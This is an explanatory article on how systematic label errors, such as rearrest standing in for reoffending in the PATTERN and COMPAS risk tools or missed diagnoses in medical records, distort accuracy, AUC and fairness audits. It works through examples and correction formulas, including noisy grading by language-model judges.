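# Label bias in supervised learning: how wrong labels distort accuracy, AUC and fairness audits

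## What accuracy and AUC assume about labels

In supervised learning, a program learns from past cases with recorded outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new ones. The recorded outcome of a case is its label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" in a bank's files, or "ill" or "healthy" in a hospital's. Label bias is label error that follows a pattern, especially error that affects one group of people more often than another. It distorts both the model, which learns from the labels, and the model's evaluation, in which developers compare its predictions with more labels from the same files.

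The US Bureau of Prisons uses a model of this sort. PATTERN, a points-based tool that grew out of the First Step Act of 2018, sorts federal prisoners into four risk levels, and eligible prisoners in the lower two can earn extra days of credit toward early release. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department agency whose consultants built it, describes its purpose as assessing people's "risk of engaging in crime once they are released from federal custody". Nobody has a record of all the crimes that released prisoners commit. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) instead counts people as recidivists if police rearrested them or they returned to federal custody within three years. Drunk-driving arrests counted, but other traffic arrests did not. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report from Congress's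 audit office, also substitutes rearrest or return to prison for reoffending. It opens with the share of people who are rearrested or return to prison within three years, about 45%, and a few lines later describes recidivism as reoffending.

Reoffending and rearrest are different events, because some people reoffend without being caught and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. The intended target, written Y\*, is what the tool's owners want to predict, in this case reoffending. The recorded label, written Y, is the value in the file, in this case rearrest or return to custody. Y is therefore a proxy label, a record of one thing that stands in for another.

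### Scores, thresholds and the four cells

Developers usually fit a model to one part of their labelled cases, the training data, and then run it on the rest, the test data. The model gives each test case a score, often an estimated probability. Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, and cases at or above it count as high risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should depend on how harmful false positives and false negatives are. Its running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one.

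Take ten invented people who have left prison, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Person | Score | High risk? | Rearrested (Y)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.74 | yes | no |
| D | 0.66 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.58 | yes | no |
| F | 0.45 | no | no |
| G | 0.37 | no | yes |
| H | 0.29 | no | no |
| I | 0.18 | no | no |
| J | 0.08 | no | no |

Crossing the last two columns gives the confusion matrix, which has four cells. A, B and D are true positives (TP). C and E are false positives (FP), G is a false negative (FN), and F, H, I and J are true negatives (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

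- Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, is (TP + TN) / n = 7/10 = 0.70.
- Sensitivity, the share of positives that it flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- Specificity, the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, is TN / (TN + FP) = 4/6 = 0.67.

AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. A and B each score higher than all six negatives, D scores higher than five and G scores higher than three, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

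Accuracy depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Among the women in the PATTERN review, 5.5% had an arrest for violence within three years, so a rule that called every woman low risk would have been right 94.5% of the time while identifying none of the women who were arrested. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, even though using the model would then steer women with near-certain cancer away from advanced surgery. On 894 patients, ADNEX at the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives, an accuracy of 0.79.

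PATTERN's AUCs, calculated from each prisoner's last assessment before release, range from .745 to .776. If we randomly pick one man with a recorded return or rearrest within three years and one without, the first will have the higher general-recidivism score a little more than three-quarters of the time.

### When measured performance equals true performance

All of these formulas use the label column. They give measured performance if that column contains Y and true performance if it contains Y\*. The people using the model care about true performance. The two are equal when Y = Y\* for every test case, and otherwise only by coincidence.

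Suppose that two of the six people without an arrest did in fact reoffend. The file gives no clue which two, and the answer matters a great deal:

| Measure | Scored on rearrest | If C and E reoffended | If H and I reoffended | If C and H reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
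| AUC | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The scores, the records and the number of wrong labels are the same throughout, yet the model could be very good or no better than a coin toss at its threshold, depending on which labels are wrong. In the last column, accuracy and AUC happen to equal their measured values, although two labels in ten are wrong and both sensitivity and specificity differ from theirs.

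For accuracy the arithmetic behind this is short. With only two possible outcomes, a prediction about a mislabelled person matches either the record or the truth, never both. Let *a* be the number of mislabelled cases in which the prediction agrees with the record, and *d* the number in which it disagrees. Then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (*a* − *d*) / n.

If C and E are the hidden reoffenders, the model flagged both, so *d* = 2 and measured accuracy is 0.20 too low. If H and I are the hidden reoffenders, the model flagged neither, so *a* = 2 and measured accuracy is 0.20 too high. Measured accuracy equals true accuracy only when *a* = *d*. There is little reason to expect this from a model trained on the same records, because training pushes its predictions toward agreement with those records, including their errors. AUC has no equally short formula, because changing one person's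 label changes every pair that includes that person.

### Why a held-out test set gives no protection

A test set is meant to catch overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training cases and does badly on others. It can do this because its cases are different from the training cases, but their labels come from the same police forces and courts, under the same rules. If the police seldom patrol the places where people like H and I live, the training data will contain many such people with no arrest, and the model will learn to give them low scores. The test data will contain more such people, also with no arrest, so the low scores will look right. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this situation with a diagram in which systematic label errors in one patient group tilt the model's dividing line away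 from the best one. The paper concludes that the tilt is undetectable if the test set contains the same errors.

Newer data from the same source also do not show how closely records of rearrest and return follow crime. The 2024 PATTERN review, the fourth of its kind, used 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019, a later cohort than any before it. It properly tested whether the tool still ranks people by their chance of rearrest or return, and found that it does. The Bureau has also begun work with the University of California, Berkeley on a reconviction outcome. Using convictions might keep some arrests of innocent people from counting as reoffending, but reoffenders whom the police never catch would still be labeled negative.

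In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) split model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers use the available data to define a stand-in for Y\*. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that stand-in from each person's characteristics. Held-out accuracy and AUC evaluate only the prediction step, because evaluating the measurement step would require Y\* itself, which the data don't include. Developers who simply train on the available label also take the measurement step, usually without noticing, by assuming that Y = Y\*.

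The "oracle test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child-welfare screening, makes the assumption easier to see. We imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what worries remain. For the ten people above, such a model would have a measured accuracy and AUC of 1. With two hidden reoffenders, its true accuracy would be 0.80, whichever two they were, and better prediction could not reveal the gap.

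The assumption is also very common in research. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experimental studies of people making decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the design treated the recorded label and the intended target as the same thing. Only one of the other six looked at measurement error in the label. The assumption is harmless in some of the 66, such as a study that asked people to count jellybeans, but it limits how far the findings apply to courts and hospitals.

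### How labels go wrong

Labels fail for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish these reasons with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains the characteristics available to the model (X), facts that a human decision-maker might know but the model does not (Z), the decision made about the person (D), the intended target (Y\*) and the recorded label (Y).

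The most familiar source of label bias is the choice of a proxy. Nobody can observe "job performance" or "medical need" directly, so an organisation uses data it already has, such as managers' reviews or, in one widely deployed health algorithm, the cost of care. Those data may be recorded perfectly, but the organisation makes an error when it treats them as performance or need.

A second source of wrong labels is earlier human decisions recorded as facts. A diagnosis in a medical record, for instance, is a doctor's conclusion. Petersen and colleagues give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the small heart vessels that doctors underdiagnose and that researchers believe affects mainly women. If a doctor misses the disease, the patient is labeled healthy in the training data.

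Labels can also be wrong because an instrument or annotator errs, as when a diagnostic test misses a case or a paid rater marks a harmless comment as toxic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats annotation as a measurement process, in which each label reflects both the property of interest and the rater's cognitive, contextual and social circumstances. On that view, two raters may disagree about the same item partly because their circumstances differ.

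In the causal diagram, these three routes all lie on the path from Y\* to Y. In each, the record misstates the person's true state. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome measurement error. It can affect any prediction task, including those where no decision influences the outcome, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal.

The remaining route is different in kind, because the outcome that matters never took place where anyone could record it. It arises when the decision D itself affects what happens next, and the framework breaks it into four problems:

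- *Selective labels.* A court learns whether a defendant commits a new offence on bail only if a judge grants bail.
- *Intervention effects.* A hospital treats a high-risk patient, the patient recovers, and the file shows a good outcome. If the target is risk without treatment, that label is wrong, although it reports correctly what happened. Models trained on such files underestimate the risk of exactly the people who respond best to treatment.
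- *Selection bias.* Past decision-makers favoured some kinds of people over others, so the cases with known outcomes do not resemble the population.
- *Confounding.* Something missing from the data, such as what a social worker heard on the telephone, influenced both the decision and the outcome, and this defeats the standard statistical corrections for the other three.

Measurement error can be checked by measuring again. A hospital can retest a patient or have three more doctors read the scan. But no further measurement will show what a detained defendant would have done on release, so an analyst has to infer it using assumptions.

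Real labels often have more than one flaw. Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending, it records a police officer's decision, and it is missing for anyone still in custody. Papers therefore use the term "label bias" differently. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies it to badly chosen proxies, whereas *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, excludes the choice of label from the term. The broader usage is more useful for judging accuracy and AUC, since the formulas give the wrong answer whether the fault lies in the choice of label or elsewhere.

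### Random label error and label bias

The effect of label errors depends on which cases are mislabeled. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Uniform error affects every case with the same probability. Class-dependent error has one rate for cases that are actually positive and another for cases that are actually negative, as when a test misses a fifth of sick people but almost never flags a healthy person. Feature-dependent error varies with a person's characteristics, and when the characteristic is race or sex, it is group-dependent.

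Random error is the milder problem. Petersen and colleagues note that if labels flip at random within a patient group, a model may still learn the correct dividing line, though it will need more data to find it. Measured performance then understates true performance, because correct predictions count as errors when the labels are wrong. In standard chest X-ray datasets, the oldest patients have the noisiest labels, so a model could appear unfair to them even if it works equally well for all ages.

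Random label errors can still do harm because they preserve only the dividing line at a probability of 50%, and many decisions use a different threshold. If a tenth of all labels flip at random, a group of patients with a real risk of 1% will have a recorded rate of about 11%, and a model that accurately learns the recorded rate will put them above ADNEX's 10% threshold.

Systematic label errors affect what the model learns as well as how it scores. Where doctors underdiagnose women, the model learns to classify women with those symptoms as healthy. Because these errors don't average out, collecting more records of the same kind only makes the model more confident in that wrong classification.

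### Fairness measures use the same column

A fairness audit typically computes the quantities above separately for each group and compares them. Three criteria dominate:

- *Equal error rates* (or error-rate balance): the groups have the same false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and the same false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP).
- *Predictive parity*: among people flagged as high risk, the same share in each group turn out positive, TP / (TP + FP).
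- *Calibration across groups*: people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to.

All three measures need a label for every person. As Bakalar and colleagues observe, using such measures implicitly assumes that the labels faithfully represent the desired target of prediction, and papers that mention possible label bias rarely measure it. Demographic parity needs no labels because it requires only that the model flag an equal share of each group, but without labels it cannot distinguish right decisions from wrong ones.

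The best-known quarrel over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its errors fell unequally: when the score was wrong about Black defendants, it tended to be too high. Defenders replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity and calibration. Both findings can hold at once. If *p* is the share of a group who are positive and PPV the share of flagged people who are positive, then the definitions give

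false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose two groups both have a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are positive, their false positive rates must be 30% and 13%, respectively. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) recounts how this conflict led to a great deal of technical work on trade-offs between fairness criteria.

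But *p* is also calculated from the labels. If two groups reoffend equally often but police arrest them at different rates, *p* will differ between them, and a trade-off will appear unavoidable even though their actual reoffending does not require one. The COMPAS documents are inconsistent about whether the score predicts reoffence or rearrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites a practitioners' guide that describes the score as predicting a new "offense" within two years, and adds that the rate in the data is actually a rearrest rate. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), the tool's documentation defines recidivism as a new "arrest" within two years. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. The conclusion about reoffence needs evidence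 about policing that the scores and arrest records do not contain.

A fairness audit based on recorded labels can give the wrong result. Petersen and colleagues state that equal performance across groups on a test set is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal true performance. Random noise in one group's labels can create an apparent gap where none exists, and systematic error can hide a real one. In an experiment with deliberately corrupted image labels, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that the measured gap between groups shrank while the true gap grew.

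In an audit of PATTERN's general-recidivism tools, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely than white people with the same score to have a recorded rearrest or return to custody, so the tools overpredict their risk relative to white people's. The recidivism records don't show whether police arrest members of these groups more or less readily than white people for the same conduct. If police arrest members of one group more readily, the difference in actual reoffending between that group and white people is larger than the audit shows, and the overprediction is worse. If police arrest them less readily, the difference is smaller and might vanish.

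## Calculations when label errors are random within each class

Usually nobody knows which labels are wrong, so an analyst can calculate the gap between measured and true accuracy only by assuming something about how the errors arise. The simplest useful assumption is class-dependent error, which machine-learning researchers also call class-conditional label noise. Under this assumption, every truly positive example has probability ρ+ of being mislabelled, and every truly negative example has probability ρ−. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published the version with a single rate for both classes in 1988, and Natarajan and colleagues analysed learning with two separate rates in 2013.

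The assumption that label errors are random within each class is stronger than it looks. Among people who are ill, it means that those with obvious symptoms are as likely to go undiagnosed as those with faint ones, so the labels of ill patients with high model scores are no more accurate than those of other ill patients. The assumption fails when the chance of error varies from person to person within a class, and the next section gives the calculations for that case. But even the fairly mild kind of error assumed here distorts several common measures.

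### Accuracy

Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of people who are truly positive, and let Se and Sp be the model's true sensitivity and specificity. A prediction about a true positive can match the record in two ways. Either the model flags the person and the label is right, which has probability Se(1 − ρ+), or the model misses the person and the label is wrong too, which has probability (1 − Se)ρ+. The same reasoning applies to true negatives, with Sp and ρ−. Weighting the two classes by their size gives, on average,

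measured accuracy = *p*[Se(1 − ρ+) + (1 − Se)ρ+] + (1 − *p*)[Sp(1 − ρ−) + (1 − Sp)ρ−].

If both rates equal ρ, each bracket becomes (1 − 2ρ) times the true figure, plus ρ, and the formula shrinks to

measured accuracy = (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy + ρ.

When a tenth of all labels are flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 0.87 has a measured accuracy of 0.796, and one with a true accuracy of 0.88 has a measured accuracy of 0.804. Both measurements are too low, but the better model still scores higher, as it does for any flip rate ρ below one half. Diochnos (2026) proves the equivalent statement for error rates in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* and credits it to Angluin and Laird. The result holds even when none of the candidate models is perfect.

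The models become harder to tell apart, because the label errors shrink the difference between them by the factor 1 − 2ρ without shrinking the sampling error. Diochnos derives a guarantee for choosing the best of a finite set of models, in which the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)². If 10% of the labels are wrong, the guarantee requires about 1.6 times as many examples as with clean labels, and if 40% are wrong, it requires 25 times as many.

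Label errors do more damage when their rates differ between classes. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are truly positive, that 30% of them are wrongly labeled negative, and that the other 700 people are all labeled correctly. A classifier with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 correctly flags 240 of the 300 positives and correctly clears 630 of the 700 negatives, so its true accuracy is 0.87. However, 72 of the 240 people it correctly flags are labeled negative and count as false alarms, while 18 of the 60 positives it misses are also labeled negative and count as correct. Measured accuracy is therefore (168 + 18 + 630) / 1,000 = 0.816. Just over half of the 142 measured false alarms are people the classifier flagged correctly.

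A second classifier has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.85. It is truly better, with an accuracy of 0.88, but it measures 0.799. A third rule simply flags nobody:

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.870 | 0.816 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.790 |

The reversal occurs because measured accuracy gives sensitivity too little weight. True accuracy weights sensitivity by *p* = 0.30 and specificity by 0.70. Measured accuracy weights sensitivity by only *p*(1 − 2ρ+) = 0.12 and specificity still by 0.70. The second classifier's extra 0.15 of sensitivity therefore adds 0.045 to true accuracy but only 0.018 to measured accuracy, while its 0.05 lower specificity subtracts 0.035 from both. If more than half of all positives went unrecorded, the weight on sensitivity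 would be negative, and measured accuracy would rise whenever a model missed more positives.

The rule that flags nobody is nine percentage points more accurate on the recorded labels than on the true ones, because positives wrongly recorded as negative count as correct predictions. On the recorded labels, its accuracy is less than one point below that of a classifier that finds 95% of the true positives.

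The first and second classifiers could also be one model with two thresholds, since the second flags more people of both kinds. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy on the recorded labels would then choose the worse of the two, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

### AUC

AUC compares recorded positives with recorded negatives, so the useful quantities are the shares of each recorded class that don't belong there. The contamination share α is the fraction of recorded positives who are truly negative, and β is the fraction of recorded negatives who are truly positive. Both follow from the error rates and the prevalence:

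α = (1 − *p*)ρ− / [*p*(1 − ρ+) + (1 − *p*)ρ−]

β = *p*ρ+ / [*p*ρ+ + (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ−)].

In the example α is 0, because no true negative has a positive label. The file has 790 recorded negatives, of whom 90 are truly positive, so β = 90/790 = 0.114.

Now draw one recorded positive and one recorded negative at random and ask how often the first has the higher score, counting ties as half. There are four possibilities:

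| Recorded positive is truly | Recorded negative is truly | Probability of this pair | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | true AUC |
| positive | positive | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| negative | negative | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| negative | positive | αβ | 1 − true AUC |

The chance is one half in the middle rows because both people come from the same true class, and under the assumption their labels carry no further information about their scores. Multiplying across and adding down, the true AUC has the coefficient (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ, which simplifies to 1 − α − β. The remaining terms are half of (1 − α)β + α(1 − β), plus αβ, and they add up to (α + β)/2. So

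measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) give a longer derivation of this result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, writing AUC as an average over thresholds. In the example, a true AUC of 0.90 gives a measured AUC of 0.886 × 0.90 + 0.057 = 0.854. The label errors multiply the distance from 0.5 by 1 − α − β, here reducing it from 0.400 to 0.354. A model that ranks at random still has a measured AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has only 0.943.

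Other researchers have since derived special cases of the formula. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) concerns scores meant to predict when a language model's answer is wrong. For random label noise at rate *q*, it derives a measured AUC of (1 − 2*q*) × AUC + *q*, which is the formula with α = β = *q*. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, study the maximum AUC that any model could reach on a task. Replacing a share ν of the labels with random ones of the same prevalence changes this maximum to (1 − ν) times its old value plus ν/2. They use this known change to test methods for estimating the maximum on real data, where its true value is unknown. A method must be wrong if its estimates fall outside the range the formula allows.

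The contamination shares can be far larger than the error rates behind them, and with rare outcomes they usually are. Suppose that 5% of labels flip in each class and the true AUC is 0.90:

| Prevalence | α | β | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.001 | 0.56 |

A true accuracy of 0.90 would appear as 0.86 in all three rows. When only one person in a hundred is truly positive, a 5% error rate wrongly labels about five of the other ninety-nine as positive, so most of the recorded positives are actually negative.

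Hospital data show the same imbalance. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes with a validated set. The records missed 564 of 3,952 true cases (14%) and wrongly labelled 771 of 33,699 healthy women (2.3%). Although the second rate is lower, the 771 false diagnoses make up 18.5% of the recorded positives, while the 564 missed cases make up only 1.7% of the recorded negatives. If the errors were random within each class, a true AUC of 0.80 would measure about 0.74 on these labels, and almost all of the loss would come from the false diagnoses. When the researchers added further errors to their test labels, false positives lowered AUC much more than missed cases did.

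### What "immune to corruption" means

Menon and colleagues describe AUC as "immune to corruption", meaning that label errors preserve the ranking of models by AUC, though not the AUC values themselves. As long as α + β is below 1, measured AUC rises whenever true AUC rises. The model with the highest expected AUC on the recorded labels therefore also has the highest true AUC, and a developer can pick it without knowing α or β.

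The same holds for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which follows the same formula. The first two classifiers have true balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90 and measured values of 0.810 and 0.854, which are in the right order, although ordinary accuracy ranks the two classifiers in the reverse order. For the rule that flags nobody, the true and measured values are both 0.50.

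To test the claim, Menon and colleagues flipped training labels at random, trained a small neural network on them and scored it on clean test labels, repeating this 100 times for each setting. With 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, the AUC fell only from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam-detection dataset of 4,601 emails, and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits. The losses were larger in small datasets with heavy noise, as the theory predicts, because the differences between models shrink by a factor of 1 − α − β and detecting them takes more cases.

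Those test labels were clean. If the test emails had carried errors at the same rates as the training emails, the spam model's measured AUC would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.951, according to the formula. Anyone looking at that score would have concluded that the training had failed, even though it had worked. The immunity therefore does not extend to the AUC value, and what a rule such as "deploy only above 0.80" requires of a model depends on the test labels.

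It also does not extend to comparisons between groups, because each group has its own α and β. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90 in two groups, and 30% of positives go unrecorded in both. If half of the first group is truly positive, its β is 0.23 and its measured AUC is 0.81. If a tenth of the second group is truly positive, its β is 0.03 and its measured AUC is 0.89. An auditor would report a gap of eight points even though the model ranks both groups equally well, and a real gap could be hidden in the same way.

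The choice of threshold does not survive either. A model that learns the recorded labels well estimates the chance of a positive record, which for a person with true risk *r* is

recorded risk = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × *r* + ρ−.

This preserves the ranking of people by risk but changes the recorded risks. With 30% of positives unrecorded, a true risk of 50% shows up as 35%, so a developer who flags everyone above a recorded risk of 50% flags only people whose true risk is above 71%. A doctor who operates at a recorded risk of 10%, the usual threshold for ADNEX, would be operating at a true risk of 14%, and patients with true risks between 10% and 14% would not get the surgery that the threshold was meant to give them. A recorded risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 50% only when ρ+ and ρ− are equal.

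Menon and colleagues find that balanced accuracy is essentially the only measure that avoids this problem. Its best threshold is the prevalence, and the recorded prevalence always corresponds to the true one. In the example, 21% of people have a positive record and 30% are truly positive, so a threshold of 21% on the probability of a positive record selects the same people as a threshold of 30% on the probability of being truly positive. For any other measure with a single best threshold, finding that threshold requires some knowledge of the error rates or the true prevalence.

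### Inverting the formulas

An analyst who does know the rates can run the calculation backwards. For AUC,

true AUC = 1/2 + (measured AUC − 1/2) / (1 − α − β),

which takes 0.854 back to 0.90. With symmetric errors, true accuracy is (measured accuracy − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ).

With unequal rates accuracy needs one more step, because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. The analyst has to go back to the four cells. In any set of *n* people of whom *m* have a positive record, the estimated number of true positives is

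(*m* − ρ−*n*) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the analyst applies it separately to the people the first classifier flagged and to those it did not. Of the 310 people flagged, 168 had positive records, so the corrected number of positives is 168/0.7 = 240. Of the 690 not flagged, 42 had positive records, so the corrected number is 42/0.7 = 60. These counts restore the true table and the accuracy of 0.87.

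The correction has come back into use because developers now have language models grade other models' answers. These grades are noisy labels, with "correct" as the positive class, and a model's true accuracy is the prevalence of correct answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its raw scores overstate true accuracies below 0.75 and understate those above it. A model that gets every answer wrong would still score 0.30, because the judge passes 30% of wrong answers.

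Every version of the correction divides by a number below 1, which magnifies sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − ρ+ − ρ− is small. If that quantity is 0.2, a chance fluctuation of two points in the raw score becomes ten points in the corrected one. Uncertainty about the error rates adds to this. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. For their judge and a raw score of 0.30, getting the interval's width below 0.1 takes about 200 human-labelled answers, split equally between right and wrong ones, however many answers the judge has marked.

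Medical statisticians have extended the inversion from the AUC to the whole ROC curve. Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, treat the scores of recorded positives and recorded negatives as two mixtures of the score distributions of the actual positives and actual negatives. They use α and β to recover those distributions, then calculate the AUC and the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, add confidence intervals for the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold and a check on whether their model fits. Both groups take α and β as known and apply their methods to a malaria study.

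### Why the recorded labels do not reveal the rates

They have to take them as known because the file is compatible with many values. For the 1,000 people above, an analyst sees 210 positive records, a measured accuracy of 0.816 for the first classifier and, for a score with a true AUC of 0.90, a measured AUC of 0.854. Even an analyst who was certain that no true negative had a wrong label could explain those figures in all of these ways:

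| Assumed share of positives unrecorded | Implied number of true positives | Implied true accuracy | Implied true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 210 | 0.816 | 0.854 |
| 20% | 263 | 0.848 | 0.880 |
| 30% | 300 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| 40% | 350 | 0.900 | 0.931 |

The data rule out values above about 46%, because the correction would then put more true positives among the people the first classifier flagged than the total number it flagged. Below that limit, these figures give no reason to prefer one row to another, and more records of the same kind would not help.

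The equation for recorded risk shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose that even among the highest-risk people in the file, only 70% have a positive record. It could be that all of them are truly positive and 30% of positives go unrecorded, or that the records are perfect and the highest true risk is 70%, and the file would look the same in both cases.

An extra assumption can make it possible to find the error rates. Menon and colleagues assume that some kinds of case are certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. The highest recorded risk must then equal 1 − ρ+ and the lowest must equal ρ−, so an analyst can estimate both rates from a model's highest and lowest predictions. Diochnos describes a similar approach for symmetric errors. If one of the candidate models is perfect, the noise rate equals the lowest rate at which any of them disagrees with the records.

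The reliability of such estimates depends on the subject. On handwritten digits, where a clearly written 3 is certainly a 3, the estimated rates were close to the real ones. On some other datasets they were off even when Menon and colleagues had added no noise, apparently because no case was certain. Probably no kind of prisoner is certain to reoffend, so if predictions from arrest data never exceeded 70%, that ceiling would be very weak evidence of how many offences go unrecorded. The estimates also depend on the type of model. An ordinary linear logistic regression can produce predictions close to 100% regardless of label quality, which would make the error rate look like zero.

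Newer methods for finding mislabelled examples without clean labels have a similar limit. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) inspects a trained classifier to find examples whose labels look wrong. At least 93% of the examples it counts are mislabelled, but the noise rate it reports is between 54% and 96% of the true rate. The method is very useful for cleaning a dataset, but as an input to the formulas above, its noise rate is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

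For most social and medical outcomes, the label error rates have to come from outside the dataset, from a sample of cases with better labels. Sun and colleagues report that the true score distributions are unidentifiable unless the contamination shares are known, meaning that no amount of data would determine them. They report that the same is true if label errors depend on the score among people of the same true class.

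When an analyst borrows rates from another study, ρ+ and ρ− can carry over to a population with a different prevalence because they describe how the recording goes wrong, but α and β cannot because they depend on the prevalence. In the gestational diabetes records, 18.5% of recorded positives were false. At a hospital with the same ρ+ and ρ− but twice the prevalence, the share would be about 10%. If its analysts corrected their AUC with the published 18.5%, they would overstate their model's performance.

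## Calculations when label errors depend on the person or the group

Real label errors tend to be more common among certain kinds of people, but the constant-rate formulas assume they are not. When errors cluster this way, an analyst may know exactly how many labels are wrong and still be unable to tell whether measured accuracy is too high or too low.

### Accuracy

Take the same 1,000 people as before. Of the 300 true positives, 90 have no positive record. The first classifier flags 240 of the 300 positives and 70 of the 700 negatives, so its true sensitivity is 0.80, its true specificity 0.90 and its true accuracy 0.87. The only thing that differs between the rows below is which 90 positives are missing from the records:

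| Who goes unrecorded | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 positives at random | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.816 |
| The 60 positives the model misses, plus 30 it flags | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 90 positives the model flags | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

If the 90 positives wrongly recorded as negative include all 60 that the model misses, those 60 count as correct predictions and the other 30 count as false alarms. Measured accuracy is therefore (60 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.03 too high. The model also appears to find every positive, although it misses one in five. If the model instead flags all 90, each counts as a false alarm, and measured accuracy is 0.09 too low.

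The usual correction for the error rate doesn't solve the problem because it assumes that errors are random within each class. With shared misses, 210 of the 310 flagged people have a positive record and none of the other 690 do. Dividing by 0.7 gives 300 true positives among the flagged people and none elsewhere, which implies an accuracy of 0.99. This is further from the true accuracy of 0.87 than the uncorrected 0.90, even though the analyst used the right error rate.

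A model trained on the records tends to learn to miss the same patients the doctors missed. The opposite can happen when a model has better information than the people who made the labels. For example, if a model finds tumours that radiologists missed, each one counts as a false alarm, so improving the model can make its measured performance worse.

The same problem arises when researchers judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the older test detects half of patients with the disease and the new one detects 80%. If the two tests err independently, both are positive in 40% of these patients, and the new test's measured sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among these patients, both are positive in 48%, and measured sensitivity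 rises to 48/50, or 96%.

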